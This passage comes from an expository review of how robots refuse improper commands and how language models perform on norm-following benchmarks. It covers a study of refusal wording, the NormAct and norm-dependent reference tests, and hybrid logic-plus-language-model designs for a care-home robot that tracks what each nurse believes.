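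The wording of a robot's reply also matters. In a study with 58 participants, a person in a video asked a robot either for a hint in a board game or to check whether another player's wallet contained money. The robot replied with a mild question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me ...?") or with a rebuke. Viewers found the rebuke too harsh for the hint request and liked the robot less for it. There was weaker evidence that they found the question too mild for the wallet request. When in doubt, a robot should therefore probably choose the milder reply, at least if it is meant to stay likeable.

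A robot sometimes has both a normative and a practical reason to refuse a command. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (2025), asked people to choose replies to commands that were improper and difficult to varying degrees, such as throwing a cup of hot coffee at somebody. Their results suggest that the robot should always mention the norm, but mention its inability only in some contexts. If the robot gives only the practical reason, people may conclude that it would otherwise have obeyed. This could be dangerous in the care home, where nurse 2 will fetch the key if the robot tells her only that the medicine cabinet is locked.

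Asking a question instead of refusing has a similar risk. Briggs and colleagues cite evidence that a robot that merely asks for clarification of an improper request can weaken people's sense that the request is wrong. Asking "Do you want the large box or the small one?" would suggest to nurse 2 that the drug is allowed. Asking "Did you hear what the doctor said about Mrs Hall's medicine?" avoids this problem because it brings up the norm.

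### Language models and unstated norms

All these systems need somebody to list the relevant events, facts and norms in advance. Language models are trained on text about far more situations than any designer could list, so researchers have tested whether the models apply the right norm without help.

*Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) uses requests that make sense only in light of a norm. Suppose someone serving drinks asks for "the mug", and there are one clean mug and two dirty ones. The speaker presumably means the clean one. If the speaker were washing up, a dirty one would be the better guess. The researchers wrote 120 scenes, kept the 51 in which the expected object got the most votes from people or tied for the most, and generated 9,000 variations from those. The scenes cover seven norms and two conflicts between norms, and each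 contains five to eight objects.

They gave twelve models the scenes in three forms. The percentages of expected answers for two OpenAI models, and the average that the researchers report for all twelve, were:

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description in English | 42.6 | 57.0 | 44.2 |
| English and a logical description | 51.4 | 59.6 | 44.1 |
| The same, with a list of the norms | 93.6 | 99.6 | 70.5 |

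Knowing which norms to consider made a large difference, but a logical description of the scene made almost none on average. Even in the 51 scenes that the researchers kept, only 31 to 65 percent of people, depending on the norm, chose only the expected object, and statistical agreement between people was weak. GPT-4.1's score of 99.6 percent therefore shows that it can apply the researchers' rules, but doesn't show that people would nearly always agree with its choice. All twelve models date from 2024 and 2025 and are no longer current.

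*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on actions rather than words. In each of 550 simulated scenes, the model is shown what an agent would see and given an everyday goal, such as reaching a rubbish bin across the road. It can reach the goal while respecting a norm, by using the crossing, or while violating it. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro together reached the goal in 67.4 percent of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7 percent. In some tasks they hardly ever followed the norm. For example, they never put the mop back after cleaning the floor.

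The researchers then gave the models different kinds of help. They ran the fullest comparison with Gemini 3 Pro (all figures are percentages):

| Help | Example for the road | Goal reached | Norm followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.6 | 21.6 | 19.5 |
| A general reminder | Follow traffic rules | 78.9 | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| The specific rule | Use the crossing | 74.9 | 70.4 | 59.6 |
| The relevant facts | There is a marked crossing | 67.5 | 67.1 | 50.2 |
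| Five norms from a database | – | 83.6 | 24.5 | 23.1 |
| A hint from a second model | – | 74.2 | 50.2 | 46.0 |

Retrieving general norms barely helped, while pointing out the relevant facts helped almost as much as stating the rule. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is noticing what matters in a scene, not knowing the norms. This seems broadly right, but some of their "facts" are close to instructions. For example, the text for the scenes about private bedrooms includes an instruction to consider whether to go in.

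Across the three models, stating the rule raised the rate of compliance to 63.8 percent, but errors in which a model sacrificed the norm to the goal or the goal to the norm rose from 6.8 to 21.9 percent of trials. For example, a robot might refuse to enter a private bedroom but give up looking for the ball its host asked for. Newer models have replaced all three, so current systems probably do better than these rates suggest. The results still show that success at a task is poor evidence of compliance with norms, and that a test which states the norm will miss the problem.

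Neither benchmark tests a norm that depends on what somebody believes. No task in NormAct requires the agent to notice that a person missed an instruction, and the objects in the other benchmark are clean or dirty regardless of who knows it. So a model could get a perfect score on both and still hand the box to nurse 2.

Researchers have tested belief tracking in language models separately, often with stories like Sally's. These stories are easy to write, but they are also common in training data. In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that a leading model of the time failed when he made small changes to such stories, such as making the container transparent. That model is long out of date, but the method is still useful for a care robot. A designer can move nurse 2 from the corridor to the doorway and check that the robot's answer changes.

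### Dividing the work

Using logic, Dissing and Bolander can prove that their robot will correctly answer questions about beliefs of any order, provided that it sees every event and that the designer has listed the possible types of event. A language model needs no such list, but nobody can prove that it will keep nurse 1's beliefs separate from nurse 2's through a long shift. A planner adds a search for the robot action that would help, which neither logic nor a language model provides by itself.

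Some hybrid systems already divide the work between components. In the NormAct experiments, a small model produced the hint by listing the relevant evidence in the scene and a possible norm. The model named the right norm in 67.3 percent of scenes, and its hints more than doubled Gemini 3 Pro's rate of compliance. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues kept an explicit record of what each character in a story believed and used it to answer questions with a language model. In the same year, Theo Olausson and colleagues used language models to translate English into first-order logic and a theorem prover to make the deductions, but their test questions did not involve belief or obligation operators. SocialBot comes closer to what a care robot needs because it turns what users say about their norms into formal statements and reasons with them, but it handles a much narrower range of sentences.

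In the care home, it would be sensible for a language model to recognise that the doctor has given an instruction about a medicine, and for a logic to record who was there to hear it. When nurse 2 asks for the box, the logic can determine whether the robot has any evidence that she knows about the instruction, and the language model can phrase the warning. The language model should not also draw the logical conclusions. In tests by Abrams and colleagues, adding a logical description lowered one small model's score from 33.7 to 12.0 percent.

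The weak point of this design is the translation from English into logic. "Nurse 2 doesn't think he can have it" could mean ¬B_n2 Pg or B_n2 ¬Pg, and people usually mean the second although the grammar suggests the first. A prover cannot tell which one the speaker meant. The robot can catch some of these mistakes if it puts the formula back into words and asks, "So she believes that it's forbidden?" before acting on it.
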